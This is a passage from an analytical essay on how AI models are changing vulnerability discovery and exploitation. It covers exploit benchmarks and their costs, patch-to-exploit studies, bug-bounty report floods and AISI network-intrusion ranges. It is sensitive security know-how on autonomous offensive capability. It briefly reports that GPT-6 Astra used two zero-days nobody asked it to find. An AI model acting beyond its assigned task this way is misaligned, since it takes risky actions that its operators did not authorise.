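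*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader range of targets, with 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit. The researchers switched off standard defences for the main test, then repeated every success with them on. The last column below shows the cost of all attempts in the main test divided by the number of successes.

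| Model | Exploits, defences off | Exploits, defences on | Average cost per attempt | Cost per success, defences off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | Not published | Not published |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | $34.55 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | $25.43 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | $21.76 | $1,303 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | $9.02 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | $3.40 | $436 |
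| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | $6.39 | $1,435 |

Of the six models with published costs, GPT-5.5 cost the most per attempt but the least per success. The defences then blocked more than four-fifths of those successes, which raises its cost per success to about $1,500, even without counting the repeat runs. They stopped four of the seven models altogether. The defences still mattered a good deal in this test, although Payer expected agents to make laborious defences useless.

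The most useful result for the dispute between Heelan and Sanfilippo comes from Wang and colleagues, who raised the time limit to six hours for two models. Opus 4.6 stopped improving within the first 30 minutes, at about 15 exploits. Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after two hours and showed no clear sign of levelling off. Extra computation helped the stronger model but did almost nothing for the weaker one, so each man's prediction was right about one of them. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also exploited different flaws. Only about half of the tasks that either model solved were solved by both, so an attacker could gain by paying for a second model instead of more attempts with the first.

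Newer models score much higher. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. ExploitGym's designers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws in the test can be exploited. By that estimate, GPT-6 Astra exploited about two-thirds of the flaws it could have.

A model may score higher on old flaws because it read about them in training, so OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench from flaws dating from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on it, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, down from 78.5% on the original. Some of that drop may come from the choice of flaws, since the original set contains only ones that experts knew or strongly suspected to be exploitable. But both models faced the same new flaws, and GPT-6 Astra scored about seven times as high with far fewer output tokens, so the quality of the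 model mattered more on this test than the number of tokens it used.

Cheng and colleagues also tested Mythos Preview on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. They used 12 contracts that thieves had exploited in 2026, after the models' training data ended. In simulation, with eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million. Smart contracts are an exception to the view that the scarce work in an attack is something other than exploitation. The exploit itself moves the money, so the thief doesn't have to move through a network but still has to launder the proceeds.

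### From patch to exploit

A patch shows attackers who use n-days what the software's makers changed, and a skilled person can work back from the change to the flaw. This used to be slow. A 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant found that 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit.

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much Anthropic's models shorten the time it takes to turn a patch into an exploit. They used 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 to the Windows kernel, for which the agents had no source code. Each model had three trials per flaw, first to trigger it and crash the program, then to build a full exploit. On Windows, a full exploit had to give an ordinary user's account complete control of the machine.

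| Target | Flaws | Mythos Preview: crashes | Mythos Preview: full exploits | Opus 4.8: crashes | Opus 4.8: full exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox's JavaScript engine | 18 | 14 | 8 | 11 | 2 |
| Windows kernel | 21 | 18 | 8 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview caused its first Windows crash in 31 minutes and a total of 18 within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. A crash alone is not a working exploit, and the eight full exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. That is a fifteenth of what Ablon and Bogart estimated for a human-made exploit, though their figure is for zero-days, which someone first has to find.

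The gap between the two models is much wider for exploits than for crashes, as it was in ExploitBench. Mythos Preview was also more consistent. Xiao and colleagues gave three models 50 trials at triggering each of 18 Firefox flaws, and Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of them. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one.

These speeds matter because patches reach users slowly. The Firefox fixes had been visible in Mozilla's public code for a median of 19 days before users received them, and Mythos Preview built its first exploit in under an hour. On Windows, a managed update service that Xiao and colleagues consider fairly fast takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's machines and doesn't force a restart until day 11. Microsoft also underestimated the risk. It had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered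 13 of those and built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that a few thousand dollars and access to a model are now the main constraint on building such exploits. Their results fit that conclusion for about two in five flaws. The human work was building the test environment and automatic checks, which the team reused for every flaw. But they tested the Firefox engine outside the full browser, and they note that a real campaign also needs targets and ways to deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

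### Searching for unknown flaws

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to see whether software could find and repair flaws without human help. According to *SoK* (2026), a later study of the contest, the teams built fully autonomous systems and tested them on real C and Java projects. In the August 2025 final, the seven teams' systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in the code and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. DARPA later put the share found at 86%, which matches 54 out of the 63 challenges counted in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, including one that the software's maintainers discovered at about the same time.

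The final used $359,000 of computation, of which only $82,000 went to language models. The average cost was about $152 per successful submission, which DARPA's announcement describes as the cost per task and compares with bug bounties that can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. Several teams could submit the same flaw, and a team could submit a flaw and its patch separately, so the cost per distinct flaw was higher. Dividing the total by the 72 distinct flaws gives about $5,000 each, excluding the cost of the two years the teams spent building their systems.

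DARPA then offered the finalists $1.4 million in prizes for using those systems on important open-source software and working with its maintainers. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If DARPA paid out all the money, it spent about $17,000 per flaw, more than three times what computation cost per flaw in the final. Prizes don't measure cost, but the computation figure leaves out the work people still had to do to get the findings to those who could fix them.

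Google's Big Sleep, an agent built by its DeepMind and Project Zero teams, found a flaw in the SQLite database in 2024, and in August 2025 Google announced 20 more in open-source software. The agent found and reproduced each flaw itself, but a human expert checked the reports before Google sent them. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that its agent Aardvark had found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of test projects, and that ten of its discoveries in open-source software had received entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Neither announcement gave a token count or a price, so we know from these projects that agents can find real flaws, but not how the number they find grows with spending.

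Anthropic's Project Glasswing is far larger. Since April 2026, the company has given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, with up to $100 million in credits, to search their own software for flaws. It has also searched open-source projects itself. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, puts the first month's total at more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations to the project.

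Carlini and colleagues used much the same simple search method that Carlini's team had used with Opus 4.6, and it takes little skill to run. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning. This is Anthropic's own anecdote, and the company doesn't say how many nights produced nothing.

It is harder to tell whether the increase in reported flaws comes from a better model or from more spending. Epoch AI counted the high and critical flaws published by 21 large organisations, and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But those organisations had just begun to search much harder, and Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denies that Mythos is better than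 other models at finding vulnerabilities.

One of Carlini and colleagues' tests avoids this problem by giving each model the same number of runs, one on each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash by severity. The older model, Opus 4.6, caused between 150 and 175 crashes at the lowest level and about 100 at the next, while Mythos Preview caused 595 at those two levels combined, roughly twice as many. Mythos Preview also gained full control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 did not gain full control of any.

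Later models show the same split. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 had improved at identifying flaws but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Heelan and Sanfilippo may be describing different stages. More tokens seem to help a lot in finding flaws, but exploiting those flaws in well-defended software has depended mainly on which model is used.

### More findings than people can check or fix

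Anthropic's search for software flaws doesn't have enough reviewers to keep up with it. By 2 November it had produced 37,966 possible flaws, of which outside experts had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The experts had reviewed 5,008 by late August, so they were reviewing about 20 a day. At that pace, the remaining 31,590 would take more than four years. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 of the possible flaws since September.

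An automatic check can confirm that an input makes a program misuse its memory, and Carlini and colleagues used one to send Mozilla 112 bug reports with no false alarms. The check doesn't establish whether a bug matters, whether somebody has already reported it or how to fix it. The defenders' side is therefore skill-limited in the two-way test, because doubling the reviewers would get more flaws to the people who can repair them, whereas doubling the tokens would lengthen the queue of reports waiting for review.

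Attackers can skip most of this work, since they don't have to review 38,000 candidates, write reports or fix anything. They can have agents try to exploit each candidate and keep the exploits that work, because a working exploit proves the vulnerability is real. The shortage of reviewers therefore slows defenders more than it would slow an attacker with the same model.

Repair has been slower still. Coopersmith (2026) shared Anthropic's totals for 22 May with an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) gives the later totals.

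| Anthropic's reports to open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of flaws patched doubled, but the number awaiting a patch tripled, because Anthropic disclosed between six and seven flaws for every patch it learned of. Anthropic explains that some delay is normal because finders conventionally give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw. By November that period had expired for every flaw disclosed in May, so the convention can't explain the whole backlog.

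In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck reports that only 217 of the 7,349 findings listed in Anthropic's public ledger were marked as fixed, 15 of them since September. This is lower than Anthropic's count of 629 because it includes only entries marked as fixed. Both counts also leave out a large part of the project. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that when partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly repair their own products, the repairs don't appear in the ledger.

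Organisations that own their code and employ engineers can fix large numbers of flaws, as Mozilla did with the 271 it found using Mythos Preview. A volunteer project that receives 30 reports in a week has no such staff.

Mass patching also creates a supply of n-days. Xiao and colleagues tried to exploit 21 patched Windows flaws, at about $750 per patch, and succeeded with eight. At that rate, trying 1,000 patches would cost about $750,000 and produce about 380 exploits. The real yield would probably be lower, because the researchers chose the 21 flaws from a class with a simple automatic check. An attacker who wanted as many of these exploits as possible before users installed the updates would be limited by their computing budget. But most attackers need only one or two exploits, and for them the cost is already too small to matter.

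### Signs of exhaustion

If flaws are as limited in number as Mozilla believes, the most heavily searched projects should run out of them first. The best candidate so far is curl, a small, widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already run several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview examined it. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and that curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it found deeper problems than the earlier tools.

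Then the reports started again. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that repeatedly scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. By November, VulnCheck counted 34 published reports about curl, 19 of which the maintainers had rejected because they didn't describe vulnerabilities. Up to 15 may therefore be genuine, which is a lot for a program that had looked almost clean in the spring, but few compared with the thousands found elsewhere. A project that rejects more than half of the reports it receives may be close to the point where searching creates more work for its maintainers than the results justify.

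Other well-searched programs show no such decline. Carlini and colleagues' thousand runs on OpenBSD produced several dozen findings in one of the most carefully reviewed operating systems, and the ten programs that Mythos Preview took over in their larger test came from a collection that Google fuzzes continuously. While working on known vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Astra used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to find. Curl is also unusually small and well maintained, so its record is a poor guide to the software that runs a hospital. No project has yet been searched by several generations of models with the same code and budget, so a month with few reports could mean either that the flaws have run out or that people have stopped looking.

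### Tokens spent and exploits produced

Published results now answer part of Heelan's request for a public count of exploits against the Linux kernel and Firefox.

Xiao and colleagues report that each Firefox trial had a limit of three million tokens. With three trials at each of two stages for all 18 flaws, Mythos Preview used at most 324 million tokens to produce its eight exploits, or about 40 million each. That is slightly less than the 50 million GPT-5.2 needed for Heelan's hardest QuickJS scenario, even though Heelan considered Firefox's engine at least ten times as complex. The better model seems to have made up for the harder target, though it also had the patch to show it where to look.

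Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 exploited 22 of 193 Linux kernel flaws, including eight with standard defences on. If each kernel attempt cost as much as the model's average attempt, all 193 would have cost about $6,700, or a little over $800 for each exploit that worked with the defences on. Mythos Preview exploited 12, including three with the defences on, although it scored higher overall.

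All of these agents started from flaws that someone else had found. Heelan asked about the whole job, from an unexamined program to a working exploit, and little has been published on that. Carlini and colleagues give costs for finding flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, but the OpenBSD flaw only crashes a machine and the FFmpeg one would be hard to exploit. OpenAI reports that experts working with GPT-6 Astra, without its usual safeguards, used previously unknown flaws to run their own code in hardened browsers. It doesn't say how many tokens that took or how often attempts failed.

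The published results also cover too few budgets to show how success changes with spending. Wang and colleagues' six-hour run comes closest, but it tracks time instead of tokens, and the defences were off. At $204 per run, a company could repeat the Mythos Preview part of ExploitBench at four budgets, from a quarter of the original to twice as much, for around $100,000, a small sum by its own standards. Until somebody does this on unknown flaws as well, outsiders can estimate the price of one more browser exploit but not whether a budget ten times as large would buy ten times as many.

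## What bug bounty programmes show

Bug bounties are rewards that organisations pay outsiders for reporting flaws, so they put a price on hacking expertise. If that expertise is getting cheaper, both the number of reports and the size of the rewards should change. Bounties also avoid a weakness of most tests, which is that someone has chosen the flaws in advance.

If computing power is replacing expertise, bounty programmes should receive many more valid reports, more of them should be duplicates, and rewards for ordinary flaws should fall towards the cost of the tokens needed to find them. If better models matter more than extra attempts, the number of reports should jump when a new model comes out. If skill still limits the search, valid reports should keep coming from a few people and rewards should not fall. Bounty programmes are a weak test of the view that the scarce work lies outside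 exploitation, because a bounty hunter can stop after proving that a flaw exists.

A hunter profits from searching as long as *R* × *v* × (1 − *d*) is more than a search costs, where *R* is the reward, *v* is the chance that a search finds a valid flaw, and *d* is the chance that somebody else has already reported it. Suppose a search costs $20 in tokens, finds a valid flaw one time in ten and can earn a $500 reward (invented figures). Without duplicates, the average search earns $50, so more people join in. Once 60% of their findings are duplicates, it earns only $20, which just covers its cost. Cutting the reward to $200 would also remove the profit, even if there were no duplicates. Cheap searching can therefore lead to many duplicates or low rewards, but not necessarily both.

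Sending unchecked reports can also be profitable. If a report costs $1 to write and one in 200 earns $500, the sender receives $2.50 for each dollar spent, while the company has to review 199 worthless reports for every good one. A large number of reports may only mean that they have become cheap to write.

### An AI system at the top of the leaderboard

In 2025 the start-up XBOW entered its automated hacking system on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programmes for many companies. The system reached first place on the US leaderboard. That August, Waisman (2025) announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that it had since reached first place on the global leaderboard too. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcomes of nearly 1,060 reports.

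| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Programme fixed the flaw | 130 |
| Programme accepted the report but had not fixed the flaw | 303 |
| Someone had already reported it | 208 |
| Informative, but not a flaw the programme would act on | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| Awaiting a decision | 158 |

Programmes had accepted 433 of the 886 reports with an outcome, or 49%, so the company's figures don't support its statement that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue. Some of the other reports described real flaws of kinds that the programmes' rules excluded.

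Other people had already reported about a third of the real flaws that XBOW's system found, if all the duplicates were real flaws. Ablon and Bogart found much less overlap between a private stockpile and public disclosures, but the stockpiled flaws were worth keeping secret and harder to find than most flaws on public websites. The overlap in XBOW's findings suggests that its system was mostly doing what human hunters already did, at a larger scale.

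People still did part of the work. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that people chose the targets and validated the findings, a step HackerOne required for AI reports. Staff also helped interpret each programme's rules, though not always successfully. One programme removed XBOW because its rules banned automatic scanners. According to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who led the work, credits its success to ordinary software that checked the findings. Heelan considers this kind of verifier essential.

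Computing power, or the money to pay for it, seems to have limited XBOW too. HackerOne had hundreds of thousands of potential targets, and XBOW built a scoring system to choose among them because it couldn't afford to examine them all. This is some evidence that more computing power would have produced more reports, although a person would still have had to check each one.

First place is weaker evidence of exceptional ability, because a leaderboard rewards volume and most of the 303 accepted but unfixed reports went to disclosure programmes, which generally pay nothing. XBOW doesn't give its earnings or computing costs, so outsiders can't calculate its cost per success. After reaching the top, it shifted its focus to testing customers' software before release. Bounties may have paid less than customers did, or first place may simply have already served its purpose as publicity.

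### Agents scored in dollars

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, tried to measure what agents' findings would be worth. They rebuilt 25 real systems, complete with servers and databases, and selected 40 flaws for which organisations had paid bounties of between $10 and $30,485. Each flaw provides three tasks:

- In Detect, the agent gets the code and a running copy of the system, and has to find a flaw and prove it with an exploit. The main check is that the exploit works on the current version but fails after a repair.
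- In Exploit, the agent also gets details of a particular flaw.
- In Patch, it has to repair that flaw without breaking the software.

The researchers then convert the tasks an agent completes into the money that organisations paid for the same work.

The published results date from May 2025, so they describe models much weaker than today's. Agents had up to three attempts per task. OpenAI's Codex running o3 had the best Detect score at 12.5%, or five of 40 tasks, worth $3,720. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best Exploit score at 67.5%. Two versions of Codex reached 90% on Patch, each earning a little over $14,000.

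Finding a flaw was therefore much harder for these agents than exploiting one that somebody had described. The newer models tested on Chrome's and Firefox's JavaScript engines had more trouble with exploitation, probably because the targets were different. One BountyBench flaw let any user of a web service delete another user's project, because the service never checked for permission. Such a flaw takes little work to exploit once someone has pointed it out, whereas a modern browser has several more defences to overcome.

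BountyBench can't show how earnings grow with spending. Zhang and colleagues limited the five agents they built to 50 model calls per attempt, each with at most 8,192 input and 8,192 output tokens. That comes to less than a million tokens, compared with the 50 million that AISI later allowed on its CTF tasks. The dollar score also doesn't subtract the cost of computation, and it assumes that no rival reported the flaw first. A few large bounties can dominate the score because the most valuable flaw is worth 3,000 times as much as the least valuable.

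### curl before and after the money stopped

The maintainers of curl publish an unusual amount about the bug reports they receive. They started a bounty with HackerOne in April 2019 and ended it on 31 January 2026. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) describes the closure as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". In 2025 people had begun sending the project large numbers of worthless AI-written reports, and the maintainers hoped that ending the reward would remove the incentive to send them.

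The worthless reports mostly stopped, but the total number of reports rose. In April, curl's founder Daniel Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that submissions were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. The maintainers were confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, equal to or slightly above the share in 2024, before AI reports became common. Many of the rest described real bugs that didn't affect security. By late May, according to *The pressure* (2026), submissions were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day.

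If the confirmed share was the same in both years, the number of valid reports also rose four- to fivefold. One report a day at that share would mean about 57 confirmed vulnerabilities a year. That is between Stenberg's forecasts of nearly 50 in April and at least 60 in May.

People sent these reports knowing that curl would not pay for them. This is stronger evidence than a fall in rewards would be that searching for vulnerabilities had become easy, because people were willing to do it for credit alone. Some may also have been promoting a security tool or building a reputation that would earn them money elsewhere.

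The curl project stopped paying for reports at almost the same time as better models appeared, so its figures don't fully separate the two effects. Ending the rewards may explain why some of the worthless reports disappeared, but it can't easily explain why valid ones multiplied. Better models probably account for most of that increase.

More searching of curl is still producing results, but nearly all the new findings are minor, and an attacker would pay for few of them. When Stenberg wrote in May, curl had not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. This October the maintainers fixed one that Anthropic's OSS Scanner had found, though they think a successful attack would be extremely difficult. In November the scanner reported another 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs.

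Expert help made no obvious difference in one small case. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* describes a week that an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent examining curl, presumably with OpenAI's models. The engineer reported 22 issues, and by then the maintainers were treating one as a confirmed vulnerability. That share is lower than for ordinary reports, but professional reviews often include minor problems that a bounty hunter would leave out.

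### More reports on every platform

HackerOne's figures show a similar rise across many programmes. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) dates the start of the AI-driven increase to February 2026, when more advanced models and tools came out and reports more than doubled. The third quarter was the busiest on record, with 130% more reports than a year earlier and 22% more than the second quarter.

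Lee, who runs the platform's operations, calls the period up to January the "human-only submission era", although XBOW topped the leaderboard in 2025 and curl was already receiving AI reports. Still, the sudden increase followed the release of better models, which fits Sanfilippo's view better than a gradual rise in spending would. The later growth is harder to interpret, since it could come from more people using those models, the same people spending more, or newer models.

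Duplicates have increased most in programmes that cover open-source code, as the first view would predict. Lee says this is partly because several people run AI scanners on the same public code, but he doesn't give the duplicate rate. Sprague (2026) argues in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* that people who use the same models share the same blind spots, which leaves room for human expertise. Sprague is HackerOne's chief executive and has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Paina and colleagues also found in their tests that models tend to miss the same bugs.

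Other programmes report the same pressure. The software company Elastic used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year, but the number rose sharply in the first half of 2026. Its analysts spend most of their time on reports that they close without action. The Internet Bug Bounty, which funded rewards for flaws in open-source software, paused in the spring. HackerOne explained that people were finding flaws faster than they could be fixed, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Without that money, the Node.js project stopped paying for reports. GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its programme into a public and a private scheme in July, according to Hale's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026). Smaller companies closed their programmes. Splunk cautions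 that the figures don't prove AI caused every increase.

On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws under its open-source programme, which had paid between $100 and $31,337. It plans to announce a new format in early 2027. Google said it stopped because "the vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It had already complained in March about imaginary bugs and trivial findings (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Intel, which had paid up to $150,000, has suspended its bounty too (Garland, 2026, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*).

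Google and Stenberg may be describing similar reports, though Google complains about them and Stenberg praises them. About 84% of the reports curl received were not confirmed vulnerabilities either. Stenberg values a report that leads to an ordinary bug fix, but a programme that pays only for vulnerabilities may count it as invalid. Google was also still offering money, which gave people a reason to send reports they hadn't checked.

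Some reviewing is now automated. HackerOne's AI agents handle nearly half of all reports by closing obvious duplicates, spam and invalid claims, and a human reviews any closure that a reporter disputes. In October the platform handled about 2.4 times as many reports as a year earlier, roughly keeping up with the rise in submissions. HackerOne says the agents match or beat its analysts on these simple decisions, but experts still judge the difficult ones. The reviewer shortage that slowed Anthropic's disclosures may therefore ease first for reports that are obviously wrong or repeated.

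### Cheaper flaws and dearer exploits

Before this year's changes, Google was paying more for outside expertise. Its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that Google paid more than 700 people a total of over $17 million, an increase of over 40% on 2024. About $2.9 million of that, or 17%, went to people Google had selected for four invitation-only events.

In May 2026, Google raised some bug bounty rewards and cut others. The table shows the main changes listed in *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026).

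| What the hunter delivers | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting takeover of the Pixel phone's security chip, with no action by the user | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| The same without lasting access | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Theft of data from the phone's secure element | $250,000 | $375,000 |

Each of these rose by 50%. Meanwhile, Chrome's base reward for a memory-safety flaw, a common kind of programming mistake, is now $500, with more for flaws that are easier to reach or exploit. Google also ended the bonuses introduced in 2025 for some more serious Chrome exploits. Researchers told SecurityWeek that some Chrome rewards are now a tenth of what they were. A complete chain of exploits against Chrome can still earn up to $250,000, plus another $250,000 for defeating one particular defence.

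This split fits the idea that AI has made ordinary flaws easy to find while the hardest exploits still require scarce skill. Google says it now wants to reward work that AI tools find difficult. But the cuts may reflect Google's needs as much as hunters' effort. Its own software can now explain a bug and suggest a repair, so a hunter's long written analysis is worth less to it. Google also expects its total payments to rise in 2026, which could happen if it buys many more reports at lower prices or awards more of its largest prizes.

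The new prices also count against the prediction in *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* that AI will destroy the market for exploits. Apple offers $2 million for exploits as powerful as those in commercial spyware, so the top of the market had not collapsed by this autumn. But these prices are only offers. Google pays nothing for its $1.5 million prize until someone wins it, and may have raised the prize because the phone's defences improved, not because experts became scarcer.

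Zero-day brokers, who buy exploits and resell them to governments, advertise prices too. Their lists have the same limits, and a broker can use a large headline figure to attract sellers. The list doesn't show how many exploits the broker bought, what it paid, or how long each one kept working. If prices for the same exploit fell steeply while buyers still wanted it, that would be good evidence that it had become cheap to produce. A high price alone could reflect a shortage of experts, strong demand or a harder target.

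### Figures a platform could publish

Bounty data describe honest hunters, who work under different conditions from attackers. A hunter who submits a thousand reports and has half of them rejected loses only time and some reputation, with no risk of being caught. Companies also invite hunters to test their systems, so a successful report doesn't show that an intruder could have stayed hidden. Programmes choose which flaws to pay for, so when a company excludes a common kind of flaw, the number of valid reports can fall even if hunters find just as many flaws.

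The public figures also don't show who finds the flaws. HackerOne reports the number of submissions but not how many people produced the valid ones. Since this summer it has required hunters to verify their identities before submitting to paid programmes, so it could now count people instead of accounts. It could publish monthly figures for the number of different valid flaws by severity, the share found by the top 1% of hunters, and the share found by people with no previously accepted reports. Skill would be losing importance if newcomers were finding a growing share of the serious flaws. If the same few people still found most of them, AI would be making experts more productive without replacing them.

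A platform could also use duplicates to estimate how many flaws remain. If one group of hunters finds 60 flaws in a program, another independently finds 50, and 30 of these are found by both, the program contains about 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100 flaws of the kind they can find. Two groups using the same model would overlap more than independent groups, which would make the estimate too low. The platform would therefore need to know which models people used, but for now it relies on them to say so. Stenberg notes that curl's reporters rarely name their tools, and he recognises AI reports by their wording and by how closely the duplicates match.

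To compare prices fairly, a platform would have to track the average payment for one kind of flaw in programmes whose rules stayed the same. It would also need hunters' token bills. If the payment fell from $5,000 to $500, a hunter who spent $400 on tokens to find the flaw would keep $100, while one who spent $4 would keep $496.

A platform could help answer this by running a version of the proposed CTF experiment on real software. It would randomly assign newcomers and veterans different amounts of token credit, then count the valid flaws each group reported on the same programmes over several months. It could also count duplicate reports, which a set of CTF tasks can't do. If larger credits mostly produced more duplicates, hunters would need a better model or a new idea more than a bigger budget.

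## Does it work against a whole network?

Unlike a bounty hunter, an intruder still has to cross the victim's network to reach anything worth stealing. According to the third view, attackers will get stuck at this step. The most detailed public evidence comes from AISI, which has published results for three cyber ranges.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first corporate range is called The Last Ones. The agent starts with access to a small, weakly defended network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI has published two estimates of how long this would take a human expert, 14 hours and 20 hours.

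The lower estimate comes from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With ten million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

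Each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps. AISI later reported that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens, about six more than with ten million. If that pattern continued, it would need nearly 400 times as many tokens to average all 32 steps, which would cost over $30,000 per run at AISI's price of $85 per 100 million. The real cost would probably be higher, because the later steps take experts longer. The best run in the seven-model study completed 22 steps, which made up only about six of the 14 hours an expert would need for all 32. The other ten steps would take an expert an average of 48 minutes each, compared with 16 minutes for each of the 22 completed steps.

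Mythos Preview finished the range in three of ten attempts with 100 million tokens. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts and about 18 in the seven that failed. Its overall average was six steps higher than Opus 4.6's with the same number of tokens, which is about what Opus had gained from a tenfold increase in tokens. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, so if another tenfold increase would have helped Opus as much as the last one, switching models achieved the same gain for about half the price.

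AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The most recent models in the seven-model study averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and none completed more than three. Mythos Preview also failed to finish, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. Mythos Preview's rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, since two sets of ten runs by an unchanged model would differ by at least three about a quarter of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence of a real improvement.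 AISI points out that a model can improve substantially between releases, so an attacker might benefit from a better model without a new product release.

Completing an attack like The Last Ones soon stopped being unusual. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that a small set of closed models are no longer the only ones that can attack weakly defended company networks unaided. But both ranges shared a weakness with CTF tasks, because their designers had built in a route for the agent to find.

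### Zero Energy

AISI removed that route from its third range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, calls it the institute's hardest range so far. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The designers worked out in advance how someone might attack the network and had experts review its defences.

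The models received only a general goal, to break into the company's network. *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”* (陈, 2026) reports that AISI had hoped the range would remain useful for some time. Two models solved it the first time AISI used it.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 | About $10 |
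| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | About $11 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. The two successful models cost about the same per hour, but GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper overall because it finished sooner. Its fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared that time with the five months people spent creating the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. AISI hasn't said how long human attackers would take.

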